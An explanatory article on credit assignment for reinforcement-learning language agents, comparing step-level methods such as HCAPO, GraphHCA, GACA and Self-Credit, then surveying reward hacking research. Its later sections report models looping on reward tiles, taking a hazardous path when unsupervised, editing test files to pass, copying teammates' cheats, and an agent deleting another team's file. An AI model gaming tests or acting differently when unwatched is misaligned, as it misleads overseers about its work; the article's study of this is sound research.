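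Their result for full-return learning concerns variance. Without discounting, the variance of the return after taking action $a$ in state $s$ is:

$$\text{Var}(s,a) = \text{variance arising at this step} + \mathbb{E}[\text{Var}(s',a')]$$

where $s'$ and $a'$ are the next state and action. One-step learning leaves out the last term, because it treats the next estimate as fixed. In full-return learning, randomness at a late step adds noise to the estimate for every earlier state that can lead there. The number of affected states grows exponentially at first and then linearly. For example, if each state has three possible predecessors and there are 1,000 possible states at each step, the noise reaches about 3 states one step back, 9 two steps back and 27 three steps back. It reaches most of the 1,000 after about seven steps, and from then on each further step back adds a roughly constant number.

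Arjona-Medina and colleagues also varied the delay in an experiment called The Choice. The agent's first action determines whether it gets a bonus, and nothing it does afterwards matters. Random events then add to or subtract from its score, and the agent sees only the total at the end. The table shows the average number of runs before the agent reliably chose the right first action, over 100 trials.

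| Delay in steps | Q-learning with traces | Full-return learning |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 66,141 | 10,921 |
| 20 | 171,572 | 22,911 |
| 30 | 305,894 | 41,922 |
| 40 | 466,531 | 56,945 |

When the delay quadrupled, Q-learning took 7.1 times as long and full-return learning 5.2 times as long. This growth is steep but does not look exponential. Q-learning's time grew 2.6-fold between delays of 10 and 20 steps, and if it had kept growing 2.6-fold with every 10 steps, it would have needed about 1.15 million runs at 40 steps. RUDDER's own method needed about 3,100 to 4,100 runs at every delay from 10 to 35 steps.

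The researchers designed this task to expose the weakness of full-return learning, but full-return learning still beat Q-learning at every delay. One reason may be that this version of Q-learning clears its traces after every exploratory action. The noise in full-return learning showed up as variation in learning time. At a delay of 40 steps, its standard deviation across trials was 54,150 runs, almost as large as its average, compared with 3,515 for Q-learning.

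### Late effects, weak effects and many routes

Delay is only one reason why credit assignment is hard. Pignatelli and colleagues distinguish three difficulties, which they call depth, density and breadth.

Depth is the number of steps between an influential action and its outcome. Sometimes the agent has to do more before the action leads to a reward, as when the robot picks up a key card and must then reach the door. In other cases, like The Choice, later actions make no difference and the algorithm has to learn to ignore them. Methods that give more credit to recent actions do badly in both cases. If the robot wanders for hundreds of steps between picking up the card and opening the door, these methods reinforce the wandering more than the pick-up.

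Density concerns how often actions affect the outcome at all. It is low if chance decides most of what happens, or if only a rare sequence of actions succeeds. Researchers often confuse this with delay, but an action can have a large and reliable effect that arrives late, or an immediate effect that is almost always zero. Pignatelli and colleagues use a measure that compares the distribution of returns $Z$ with and without knowledge of the action. A task is $\varepsilon$-information-sparse if:

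$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(P_{\pi}(Z \mid s,a) \,\|\, P_{\pi}(Z \mid s)\big)\big] \le \varepsilon$$

$D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far apart two distributions are. If the robot succeeds half the time whatever it does, knowing the action doesn't change the probability of success, so the measure is zero.

Breadth is the number of different routes to the same outcome. Many routes make success easier to find but credit harder to assign, because no single decision is essential. Common algorithms such as PPO tend to stop exploring after they find a few good routes, so their estimates for the others remain poor. The robot may then deliver every parcel during training but fail when builders close its usual corridor.

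### Finding a reward and learning from it

A policy may also fail to learn because it never encounters the reward. Exploration is the search for a successful run, and credit assignment is working out which actions made that run successful. The 100-state chain needs no exploration, since every run ends in a reward.

In *Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning*, Osband, Doron and colleagues (2019) test exploration with a problem called deep sea. The agent starts in the top left corner of an $N \times N$ grid, moves down one row per step and chooses whether to go left or right. Each move to the right carries a penalty of $0.01/N$ points, but going right every time earns 1 point. Random choices succeed with probability $2^{-N}$, about one in a million for a 20 by 20 grid, so the chance of even one success in 10,000 random runs on that grid is below 1%. No method can assign credit for a reward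 that is not in the data, and the small penalties push the agent to the left. Of three algorithms tested on grids of up to 50 by 50, only Bootstrapped DQN, which was designed for exploration, did well.

Pignatelli and colleagues suggest that if the data contain enough successful runs and the policy still does not improve, credit assignment is probably at fault. In several studies, performance improved greatly when the algorithm replayed rare successes more often, which suggests the data already held information the algorithm had not extracted. But nobody knows in general how many successes are enough.

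Poor memory can look like poor credit assignment too. In another test by Osband and colleagues, the agent sees a cue at the first step and has to match it at the last. It then learns immediately whether it was right. An agent with a recurrent network did well with gaps of up to 30 steps and guessed at random beyond that. Its training passed errors back through only 30 steps of the network.

*When Do Transformers Shine in RL?* (2023) separates memory from credit assignment by measuring a length for each. The credit assignment length is the smallest number of future steps needed before the best action outperforms the alternatives. In its experiments, transformers, the type of network behind most language models, extended agents' memory to 1,500 steps but did not improve long-term credit assignment. So a model's ability to use much earlier information is weak evidence that training can trace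 a late failure to an early mistake.

### Discounted training and undiscounted use

The people who use a system rarely discount its results. A hospital counts a parcel as one delivery whether it arrives after 50 steps or 70. Schulman and colleagues treat the undiscounted total reward as the real goal and use the discount factor only to reduce noise, accepting some bias in return.

This bias can change which policy ranks higher. Suppose a fast policy completes 90% of deliveries in 50 steps each, a careful one completes 99% in 70 steps each, and each success earns 1 point. With a discount factor of 0.99, the fast policy scores 0.54 and the careful one 0.49, so training favours the policy that fails ten times as often. At 0.999, the careful policy scores 0.92 and the fast one 0.86. An engineer who compares only discounted returns at 0.99 would report the fast policy as better.

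Limits have the same weakness if the algorithm discounts costs. With a discount factor of 0.99, a collision at step 500 counts as 0.0066 of a collision, so a policy that collides at step 500 of every run would satisfy a limit of 0.01 expected discounted collisions per run. Developers who report that a policy meets such a limit should also report the discount factor and the undiscounted number of collisions over complete runs.

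## Dividing a final outcome among the steps that led to it

One-step updates pass a late reward back to earlier steps slowly, and learning from the full return mixes each step's effect with the noise of the whole run. Several methods try to avoid both problems by computing a separate reward or credit score for each step.

### Four ways to produce a score for a step

Potential-based shaping takes in a designer's estimate of progress and gives out a bonus for each step. The estimate, called a potential, assigns a number $\Phi(s)$ to every state, such as minus the delivery robot's distance from the door in metres. The bonus for moving from one state to the next is:

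$$F_t = \gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$$

Training adds this bonus to the ordinary reward. Over a run of $T$ steps, each potential except the first and last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the discounted sum telescopes:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t F_t = \gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If every final state has a potential of zero, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains, which the policy cannot affect. Every policy's expected return from a given start shifts by the same amount, so the best policy does not change. Ng, Harada and Russell published this result in 1999.

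Without discounting, a robot that starts 10 metres from the door collects 10 bonus points in every completed run. It gains a point for each metre it approaches and loses one for each metre it retreats. If it crashes 2 metres from the door, the potential jumps to zero, which adds the last 2 points. The bonuses therefore change only the timing of feedback. If the designers rewarded approaching without penalizing retreating, the robot could earn points by pacing back and forth. A badly chosen potential can slow learning, but it can't change which policy is best.

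RUDDER takes in complete runs with their final returns and gives out a new reward for each step. A recurrent network learns to predict the final return from the part of the run seen so far. The reward for a step is the change in that prediction:

$$\tilde r_t = g(s_0, a_0, \ldots, s_t, a_t) - g(s_0, a_0, \ldots, s_{t-1}, a_{t-1})$$

These changes also telescope, so they add up to the last prediction. If that prediction is accurate, the changes can replace the original reward because they have the same total. In the key-card example, the robot would receive the 0.6-point rise in predicted return as soon as it picked up the card. It would receive nothing for wandering between the card and the door unless that changed the prediction.

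Hindsight credit, which Harutyunyan and colleagues introduced in 2019, takes in a state, an action and a known outcome, and gives out a multiplier:

$$\rho = \frac{P(a \mid s, \text{outcome})}{\pi(a \mid s)}$$

Suppose an agent chooses each of two search queries half the time, and 80% of the successful runs used the first. The multipliers for success are 1.6 for the first query (80% / 50%) and 0.4 for the second (20% / 50%). If half of all runs succeed, multiplying these by 0.5 gives each query's success rate, 80% and 20%. An action that is just as common in successful runs as in all runs has a multiplier of 1.

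A process reward scores a single step, given what came before it. The score can come from human raters, a program or a process reward model, which is a network trained to rate steps. It does not depend on the final outcome, so it can penalise a mistake in a run that ends well. However, Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, point out that process reward models rely on costly human ratings, are sensitive to noise, and may not work well in unfamiliar situations. The scores also need not add up to the final outcome, so they can change what training optimises.

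### How GRPO treats a wrong step

GRPO with a single outcome reward gives every token in a run the same advantage, whichever step it belongs to. Yin, Yin and colleagues (2026) note in *Self-Credit* that this becomes a bigger problem as runs get longer, because one reward has to supervise more decisions.

Suppose an agent has to find the date on which a supplier's contract ends. The company's files contain an outdated draft and the signed contract. GRPO samples four runs:

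| Run | Steps | Answer | Advantage of every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Search, open draft, open signed contract, answer | Right | +1 |
| B | Search, open signed contract, answer | Right | +1 |
| C | Search, open draft, answer | Wrong | −1 |
| D | Search, open signed contract, misread the date | Wrong | −1 |

The update strengthens opening the draft in run A and weakens opening the signed contract in run D. Across the group, opening the draft and going straight to the signed contract each get +1 and −1, so the agent learns nothing about which file to open first.

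More runs would help. Suppose the agent opens each file first in half of its runs, and succeeds in a third of the runs that start with the draft and two thirds of the others. In large groups, opening the draft then has an average advantage of −0.33, which correctly discourages it. But a third of the runs that start with the draft still succeed and reinforce the mistake, and it takes about 32 runs that start with the draft before the average is two standard errors below zero. A useless step that never affects the answer has an average advantage of zero, so GRPO doesn't train the agent to drop it.

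### Estimating hindsight credit for language models

Tan and colleagues' method, HCAPO, uses the language model itself to estimate hindsight credit. After a run, the program adds the successful end state to the prompt and calculates how probable the model finds each action the agent took. If $p_t$ is the resulting score for step $t$, based on the average log-probability of its tokens, the multiplier is:

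$$\rho_t = \frac{p_t}{\text{mean}(p_1, \ldots, p_T)} \quad \text{limited to the range 0.8 to 1.2}$$

HCAPO multiplies the discounted return from each step by $\rho_t$, normalises the results across the group and adds them to GRPO's advantages.

The original ratio divides by the action's probability without knowledge of the outcome, while HCAPO divides by the average score of the run's own steps. Suppose a routine step has a probability of 0.95 with or without knowledge of the outcome, and a decisive step's probability rises from 0.3 to 0.6 when the outcome is known. The original multipliers are 1 for the routine step and 2 for the decisive one. HCAPO divides 0.95 and 0.6 by the same average, so the routine step gets the larger multiplier.

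HCAPO also sets any negative adjustment in a successful run to zero, so opening the draft in run A keeps an advantage of at least +1. In a failed run the return is zero, so the multiplier has no effect. The method therefore mainly gives extra credit to some steps in successful runs.

*GraphHCA* avoids asking the model. Zhu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *GraphHCA*, use Bayes' rule to rewrite the hindsight ratio. If an action always leads to the same next state $s'$, and the chance of success depends only on the current state, then:

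$$\rho = \frac{P(\text{success} \mid s, a)}{P(\text{success} \mid s)} = \frac{\Phi(s')}{\Phi(s)} \qquad \text{credit} = \log \Phi(s') - \log \Phi(s)$$

Here $\Phi(s)$ is the probability of success from state $s$. GraphHCA estimates it by merging identical states from all the runs in a group. A success state gets 1, a failure state gets 0, and every other state gets 0.95 times the average value of the states that followed it. A floor of 0.01 keeps the logarithm finite.

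In the contract example, the state is the open page. Two of the three runs that reached the signed contract succeeded, so its value is 0.95 × 2/3 = 0.63. The draft led once to the signed contract and once to failure, so its value is 0.30. The search results have a value of 0.44. Opening the draft gets a credit of −0.39, and opening the signed contract from the search results has a credit of +0.36.

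GraphHCA normalises the credits of all steps that leave the same state, which turns these two into −1 for opening the draft and +1 for going straight to the signed contract. It then adds GRPO's advantages. Opening the draft gets 0 in run A and −2 in run C, while going straight to the signed contract gets +2 in run B and 0 in run D. Training on the same four runs now favours opening the signed contract first.

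The calculation took about 0.14 seconds per training iteration, less than 0.1% of the total time. HCAPO's extra pass through the model took about 8% of training time. Zhu and colleagues also tried valuing each state by its best observed continuation instead of the average. This lowered success on household tasks from 95.7% to 90.1%, probably because the best continuation doesn't reflect how often the agent fails to find it.

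### Changing the weight of the outcome

*Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces GACA, which mixes two existing signals. One is the advantage of the whole run, $A^E$. The other, $A^S$, comes from an earlier method called GiGPO and compares the discounted returns of steps that began from the same observation. GACA sets the mix separately for each step:

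$$A_t = (1-\lambda_t)A^E_t + \lambda_t A^S_t \qquad \lambda_t = \min(0.5 + 0.25\,c_t,\; 1)$$

The score $c_t$ measures how improbable the agent's response was, relative to the run's average. A typical response scores 1, which gives the local signal 75% of the weight. A score of 2 or more gives the local signal all the weight. The idea is that surprising responses tend to occur where the agent had real alternatives.

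GACA would barely change the result in the contract example. With a discount factor of 0.95, the local signal for opening the draft in run A is about +0.95, because that run ended in success. Any mix of +1 and +0.95 still reinforces the mistake. A detour in a successful run gets a negative local signal only if the other runs from that state did better on average, for instance because they all succeeded sooner.

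The mix did matter in tests on household tasks with a 1.5-billion-weight model. GACA reached 96.9% success, while the best fixed mix reached 93.1%. Shuffling the scores among the steps of each run reduced success to 88.5%.

Self-Credit gets its signal from the agent's own notes. When the text of a run gets too long, the agent replaces it with a summary and cites the few earlier turns that it considers decisive. The training program then compares the citations across the group. Searches count as matching if they returned mostly the same documents. In a successful run, the multiplier for a cited turn's advantage is:

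- 2.5 if at least two successful runs and no failed runs cite a matching turn
- 1 if a failed run cites a matching turn as well
- 1.5 in other cases

In a failed run, a cited turn has its advantage multiplied by 1.5 if a matching turn is cited in at least two failed runs and no successful ones. This penalty multiplier falls to 1 during training. All other turns keep their ordinary advantage.

If runs A and B both cite opening the signed contract, and C and D do not, that step gets +2.5. But every multiplier is at least 1, so Self-Credit never reverses the sign of an advantage. The mistake involving the draft in run A still gets +1, so Self-Credit weakens its reinforcement only relative to the steps it credits more.

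### How large the gains are

ALFWorld is a text simulation of household tasks, such as heating an object and putting it away. In WebShop, an agent has to buy a product that matches a description. BrowseComp-Plus has questions that require many searches of a fixed document collection, and GAIA has research questions that require browsing and other tools. The table gives success rates or accuracy in percent. All the ALFWorld and WebShop results are for Qwen2.5 models with 7 billion weights.

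| Method and test | GRPO | Best other baseline | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| HCAPO, ALFWorld | 77.6 | 90.8 (GiGPO) | 91.4 |
| HCAPO, WebShop | 66.1 | 72.8 (GiGPO) | 73.8 |
| GraphHCA, ALFWorld | 73.4 | 94.1 (GraphGPO) | 96.9 |
| GraphHCA, WebShop | 75.4 | 82.0 (GraphGPO, GiGPO) | 82.4 |
| GACA, ALFWorld | 77.6 | 96.0 (HGPO) | 98.2 |
| GACA, WebShop | 66.1 | 79.3 (HGPO) | 83.6 |
| Self-Credit, BrowseComp-Plus (Qwen3-32B) | 33.3 | 41.4 (ECHO) | 47.0 |
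| Self-Credit, GAIA (Gemma4-E4B) | 34.3 | 32.0 (ECHO) | 39.2 |

GraphGPO and HGPO, like GiGPO, compute credit for individual steps. ECHO credits the turns that an agent chooses to keep in memory.

The evidence that step-level credit improves on plain GRPO is strong for ALFWorld, where the gains are about 14 to 24 points. The ranking of the newer methods is much less certain. Published results for GiGPO on WebShop with the 7-billion-weight model range from 72.8% to 82.0%, a wider gap than any new method's lead over its closest rival. Plain GRPO scored higher on WebShop in Zhu and colleagues' tests than HCAPO did in Tan and colleagues' tests.

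Some of the comparisons also need correcting:

- Zhu and colleagues list HCAPO at 91.4% on ALFWorld. A version that averages each step's credit with the next step's reached 96.9%, the same as GraphHCA.
- Tan and colleagues report an average of 48.3% on seven sets of search questions, against 47.2% for GiGPO. The seven scores they list for HCAPO average 47.3%, which leaves almost no lead.
- GACA's 96.9% with the smaller model comes from one training run. The researchers tested it every 5 updates and reported the best result, which favours lucky scores. After 150 updates, when GiGPO's original training stopped, it had reached 92.2%.

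Self-Credit differs from GRPO in both how it assigns credit and its use of summaries, so a fairer baseline is SUPO, which writes summaries but gives all turns equal credit. On BrowseComp-Plus, Self-Credit scored 47.0% with the 32-billion-weight model and 40.6% with an 8-billion-weight one, compared with 36.9% and 32.1% for SUPO. The test set has only 83 questions, so each is worth 1.2 points, and Self-Credit's lead over ECHO with the larger model is about five questions. Removing the penalty for repeated failures lowered Self-Credit's score with the larger model to 34.9%, and citing random turns lowered it to 38.6%, so both parts of the rule seem to help.

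### From fifty steps to days of work

These tests limit ALFWorld runs to 50 steps, WebShop runs to 15, and HCAPO's search questions to 4 turns. The longest test, BrowseComp-Plus, has a limit of 100 turns, and Self-Credit's runs averaged about 39. A task that lasts hours or days could involve thousands of actions, so these results give little evidence of how well the methods would divide credit in such tasks.

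First, the settings would need to change. GraphHCA multiplies a state's value by 0.95 for every step back from success, so any state at least 90 steps from the goal falls below the method's floor of 0.01. All such states get this same minimum value, so moving from one to another earns no credit. A discount closer to 1 would fix this, but would also make the method less sensitive to detours.

Finding steps to compare is a harder problem. In a sample of GACA's ALFWorld runs, 96% of steps shared their starting observation with at least one other step. But in a software project that takes days, two runs may never reach the same state after the first few edits. In that case, GraphHCA uses the advantage of the whole run. Training with GiGPO lowered the model's GAIA score from 23.4% to 13.3%, possibly in part because GiGPO depends on repeated states. For searches, Self-Credit can match actions by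 the documents they find, but each new kind of task needs its own matching rule.

Groups of attempts also take much more agent time on long tasks than on a shopping task, since eight attempts at a week-long project use eight weeks of it. ALFWorld's simulator checks the result exactly, which is rarely possible for a long report or a redesigned program.

### Steps that predict success without causing it

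A step can predict success without contributing to it. Suppose an agent tends to write "I have found the contract" after opening the right file. A RUDDER-style predictor that gives too little weight to the file may raise its prediction only after that sentence appears. The sentence then gets the credit, and the agent learns to write it more often.

Hindsight credit has the same weakness when the state leaves something out. If the state contains everything that influenced both the agent's choice and the result, comparing success rates after different actions shows the actions' effects. But suppose that in some runs the agent reads a helpful email before reaching the search results, and in those runs it also tends to open the signed contract. If the program treats the search results as the same state whether or not the agent has read the email, opening the contract gets credit for the email's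 effect. GraphHCA can also assign credit wrongly when chance affects the result, because it assumes that an action always has the same result. If a website sometimes fails to load, the agent's action gets credit or blame for whether the connection worked.

A direct test is to return to the same state, try different actions and see how the runs end. GACA's developers did this for 64 states from 32 household tasks, using 1,024 continuations, and compared steps with higher and lower surprise scores. Two fresh responses led to different actions 18% of the time at the high-score steps and 10% of the time at the others. But the choice of action did not clearly matter more for the outcome at the high-score steps. The estimated variation in expected return was lower there, at 0.17 against 0.25, but the margin of error was too wide to establish a difference in either direction. GACA may still improve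 training, as the shuffling experiment suggests, but its score is not good evidence of which decisions were critical.

### When step scores are wrong or change the goal

Language models can misjudge their own steps. Tan and colleagues found that HCAPO sometimes gave low scores to preparatory steps, such as walking to a place or opening a container, even though the task could not succeed without them. Averaging each step's credit with the next one's helped the larger model a lot on ALFWorld, but raised the smaller model's success only from 87.0% to 87.2%.

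*Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested a reward that depends even more on such judgements. Before each action, the agent rates its progress as positive, neutral or negative, which earns 0.1, 0 or −0.1 points. These points are not potential-based, so they do not cancel over a run, and every positive rating adds to the total. If success earns 1 point, a run that fails after 50 positive ratings gets 5 points and one that succeeds after 10 gets 2, so training on that total would favour the failed run.

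Wang and colleagues therefore phase the reward in after 40 training steps and out again by step 80, which leaves the last 20 steps to the true reward. They compared several schedules on a 1.7-billion-weight model:

| Use of the agent's ratings | Success |
|---|---|
| To guide actions only | 49.2% |
| As a reward from the start | 39.7% |
| As a reward phased in but not out | 53.2% |
| As a reward phased in and out | 56.3% |

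Unreliable ratings did more harm than good early on, and even useful ones seemed to limit the policy if they were kept too long. Phasing them out restores the original objective, but the policy may keep habits it has already learned. A more principled remedy would be to treat the ratings as a potential and reward only changes in it, provided the potential depends on the state and returns to zero at the end of each episode. Policies can also learn to exploit step rewards designed to help them.

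### A shared mistake in training and evaluation

Step scores are also becoming more common in evaluation. In *The Horizon Gap*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,547 papers on long tasks for language-model agents. They found that a single pass or fail becomes less informative as tasks get longer, so researchers replace it with more detailed step scores in both training and evaluation. They warn that the training and evaluation scores may rest on the same assumptions about what counts as progress, and so share the same errors.

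Suppose a process reward model gives higher scores to agents that open many documents, and the evaluator uses a similar model to judge their research. Training will produce agents that open more documents, and their evaluation scores will rise even if their answers are no better. Using a second model does not help much if it was trained on similar ratings or follows the same instructions.

Tan and colleagues report that redundant actions, which they define as those with a hindsight score of at most 0.9, became rarer during HCAPO training. They treat this as strong evidence that the method identifies useless steps, but training favoured actions with high hindsight scores, so the decline was likely whether or not the scores were right. The drop in average run length on WebShop, from about 7.8 steps with GRPO to 5.8 with HCAPO, is better evidence because it does not depend on the score.

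The main results for all four methods are less exposed to this error because their evaluations don't use the step scores from training. The ALFWorld simulator checks whether the agent completed the task, and the BrowseComp-Plus evaluator compares the final answer with a known one. Long tasks without a checkable result lack this protection, and developers need step scores most for these tasks. Someone has to judge a sample of the finished work without seeing the scores, then check whether the higher-scoring runs produced better results.

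## High reward without the intended result

The robot that trips the door sensor after leaving its parcel in the corridor earns full marks for a failed delivery. This is reward hacking: raising the measured reward in a way that does not achieve the intended result. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. It compares a true reward, which captures what the designers want, with a proxy, which is what training measures. The pair is hackable if two available policies exist that the rewards rank in opposite orders:

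$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') > J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi') < J_{\text{true}}(\pi)$$

Training that moves from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ looks like progress but makes the system worse.

### When nobody can hack a proxy

Skalse and colleagues describe a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point. A proxy reward that counts only the attic and the bedroom is safe if the robot always cleans a fixed set of rooms, because a set with a higher proxy score never contains fewer rooms. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it gives a higher score for cleaning only the attic than for cleaning the other two rooms.

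Even the safe proxy fails if the robot may act at random. A robot that cleans only the attic, on a random half of days, averages 0.5 on both rewards. One that cleans only the kitchen every day scores 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward, so the two rewards rank these policies in opposite order.

The main theorem generalises this to any set of policies that includes some policy together with every small variation in its action probabilities. On such a set, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all the policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same expected return. The proof relies on expected return being linear in the discounted visit counts. Unless the two rewards point in the same direction, some small change in those counts raises one return and lowers the other. The result still holds if the set is limited to policies that nearly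 maximise the proxy, or to policies that rarely act at random.

When the list of policies is finite, a useful unhackable proxy always exists, except in a degenerate case that *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) later identified. But designers can know that such a proxy exists without knowing how to find it.

The theorem does not strictly cover most deep networks, because a network has far fewer weights than there are possible camera images and so can't vary its behaviour separately for each image. But the same reasoning applies to the weights. Unless the gradients of the two returns point in exactly the same direction, some small change to the weights raises the proxy return and lowers the true return.

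That makes nearly every practical proxy hackable, but it does not mean that training will lead to hacking. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict", because it counts disagreements that training would probably never reach. For example, an agent learning to wash dishes is unlikely to find a solution to climate change, which would have a low proxy score and a high true one. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a less strict definition by Laidlaw and colleagues, which starts from a proxy that correlates with the true reward under a reference policy. Hacking occurs if the policy that maximises the proxy has a lower true return than the reference policy. Developers can test for something close to this by checking whether training made the system worse at the real task.

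### Easy rewards and free harms

With several objectives and delayed results, reward hacking commonly happens in two ways. In the first, the agent pursues a frequent, easy reward instead of a rare, important one. Suppose the delivery robot earns 1 point for each corridor marker it passes and 10 points for delivering the parcel. The markers are four steps apart, and the robot reaches the fifth as it delivers the parcel at step 20. With a discount factor of 0.99 and no energy penalty, the delivery run returns 12.6 points, while driving back and forth past the markers for 100 steps returns 15.5. Potential-based shaping would avoid this.

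A policy can also learn to pursue an easy reward over a harder one that is worth more, as happened with the length reward on hard mathematics problems. If an untrained policy delivers the parcel once in 1,000 runs and GRPO compares four runs at a time, 99.6% of groups contain no delivery. In those groups, only the markers can make one run score higher than another.

The second route to high reward without the intended result is through harms that don't lower the return. Discounting already shrinks the penalty for a late harm, as with the skipped charging stop. A harm that appears after the run has ended, or that no sensor records, has no effect on the return. Suppose the robot can save two steps, worth 0.2 points, by scraping past a fire door, and no sensor records the damage. Training favours the shortcut whether the repair costs 10 dollars or 10,000. Weights and limits don't help, because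 they apply only to things the designers measure.

### Gridworlds with a hidden score

Experiments can show both routes if the researchers know the true reward and keep it out of training. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) did this with the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small puzzles from 2017. They converted the puzzles to text and used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion weights.

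In Boat Race, the agent earns points for entering arrow tiles in the right direction, and the designers want it to complete laps. The trained models learned to step on and off a single tile instead. The 7- and 14-billion-weight models reached a measured reward of about 22, but their hidden score for progress around the track ended near 0. A much larger model, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, completed laps without training on the task. It had a measured reward of only 24 and a hidden score of 48.

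Çağatan and Zhao blame a lack of exploration, since the trained models never tried a lap. The reward also seems to have been a problem, because a lap earned barely more than the loop, which would have given even a model that tried one little incentive to prefer it.

Absent Supervisor shows the second route. A short path crosses a hazardous tile, and the agent loses points for using it only when a supervisor is present. The hidden score always counts the violation. The 14-billion-parameter model learned to take the short path and reached a measured reward of about 40 and a hidden score of about 25. Training opened a gap between the two, but it also raised both from near the minimum, so the paper's statement that training "fails to improve" hidden performance is too strong here.

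The researchers tried several remedies. GiGPO, which assigns credit to individual steps, gave the same result as GRPO on Absent Supervisor. This is unsurprising, because assigning credit more accurately does not correct a wrong reward. Prompts that encouraged exploration only delayed the exploit, and a longer memory of past steps did not prevent it. A bonus for random behaviour either made no difference or destabilised training.

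Part of the failure came from the prompts, which did not tell the models what the designers wanted. When the researchers told an untrained model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, to complete laps, its hidden score rose from −9 to 22. This was still less than half of what the Thinking version scored without being told.

### A small number of bad examples

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) tests models that do know the task. The models were given an arithmetic puzzle that required combining given numbers to reach a target. The measured reward was 1 if a test program accepted the answer. The models could also edit the files that defined the puzzle and the test, so they could pass without solving the puzzle. A separate check, which was never used in training, recorded whether the answer was correct.

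Of eight models trained directly with GRPO, two learned to cheat. The researchers then tried supervised training before reinforcement learning, a common practice. The training examples were 15,599 solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini that had passed the test. About 1.2% of them, or roughly 190, had passed by cheating.

After this preparation, most of the previously honest models began to cheat during GRPO training, but the rate depended heavily on the model. In the final evaluation, Qwen2.5-7B cheated on 96% of problems, some smaller models stayed below 20%, and Llama-3.1-8B hardly cheated.

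The proportion of bad examples seems to matter more than their number. Llama-3.2-3B's rate stayed below 20% after training on the full set, but rose to about 80% after training on only 2,000 examples, 100 of which were cheats.

The cheating carried over to other programming tasks. On HumanEval, a standard set of coding problems, another language model judged whether solutions that passed the visible tests had done so by cheating. The share judged to be cheating rose from 3% before any of this training to 38% after it for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 4% to 41% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. Rates on harder LeetCode problems were lower. These numbers are approximate because the judge's agreement with human raters was only moderate to substantial. The models used a different kind of exploit on HumanEval, which suggests that they had learned more than one specific trick.

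Cheating can also spread without further training. In experiments with 20,111 agents, Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI*, found that 94% of agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat also cheated. On a new problem with no shared record, 70% of these agents cheated, compared with 32% of agents that had earlier seen an empty record.

### Rates in finished models

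Outsiders can rarely inspect how a commercial model was trained, so they test the finished product. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on multi-step jobs such as cleaning data or speeding up a program. The jobs could be done honestly or through shortcuts, such as skipping a required check. The models took shortcuts at rates from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

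A rate of 0% in a limited sample does not rule out occasional cheating. On harder versions of the tasks, Sonnet 4.5 cheated in 1.8% of cases and Opus 4.5 in 1.2%, while R1-Zero's rate rose to 22.3%. The shortcuts were the same, but the typical honest solution took 23 tool calls instead of 12.

In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) planted loopholes in text games and had software record every use of them, so they needed no judge. They also found that models cheated more as the games became harder. Telling models that they would be replaced if they lost made little difference, though Claude and Gemini models cheated somewhat less under pressure. When models played ten games in a row, those that cheated once almost always cheated again.

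How often the models exploited a loophole depended heavily on its kind. GPT-5.4 never opened a planted answer file, but it exploited bugs in the game's code in 28% of trials. GLM-5.1 read its opponent's confidential instructions in 60% of trials but tampered with the opponent's input in only 6%.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which covers newer models, measures the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rate was 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the seven lowest rates all belonged to OpenAI and Anthropic models, and that the highest was 62.8%, for Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up disk space deleted a file that another team was still using.

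The UK AI Security Institute tested five models on cybersecurity tasks in July 2026. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five cheated, and *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026) gives each model's cheating rate.

| Test | Unit counted | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward Hacking Benchmark | One step or one chain of tasks | 0% | 13.9% |
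| Hack-Verifiable Environments | Three games in a row | 8.5% | 28.5% |
| Frontier Hazard Tracker | One run, averaged over 25 scenarios | 0.8% | 62.8% |
| UK AI Security Institute | One run of a cybersecurity task | 7.8% | 14.1% |

### Why the rates cannot be pooled

Averaging these rates or reading them as a trend over time would be a mistake, because the tests offer different loopholes, define cheating differently, and count different things. For example, a model that cheats in 10% of games, independently each time, cheats at least once in 27% of three-game trials.

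A single study can produce several cheating rates, any of which could be used in a headline. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. Without any instruction against cheating, 37.1% of successful attempts involved it. These were 15.4% of all attempts, because most attempts failed. The study's main measure, the models' propensity to cheat, was 33.0%.

An average cheating rate also doesn't show whether the cheating is concentrated in a few scenarios. Gray Swan's 0.8% could mean that a model cheated in one out of five runs of a single scenario and never in the other 24. In that case, a company whose work resembles that scenario should expect a rate closer to 20%.

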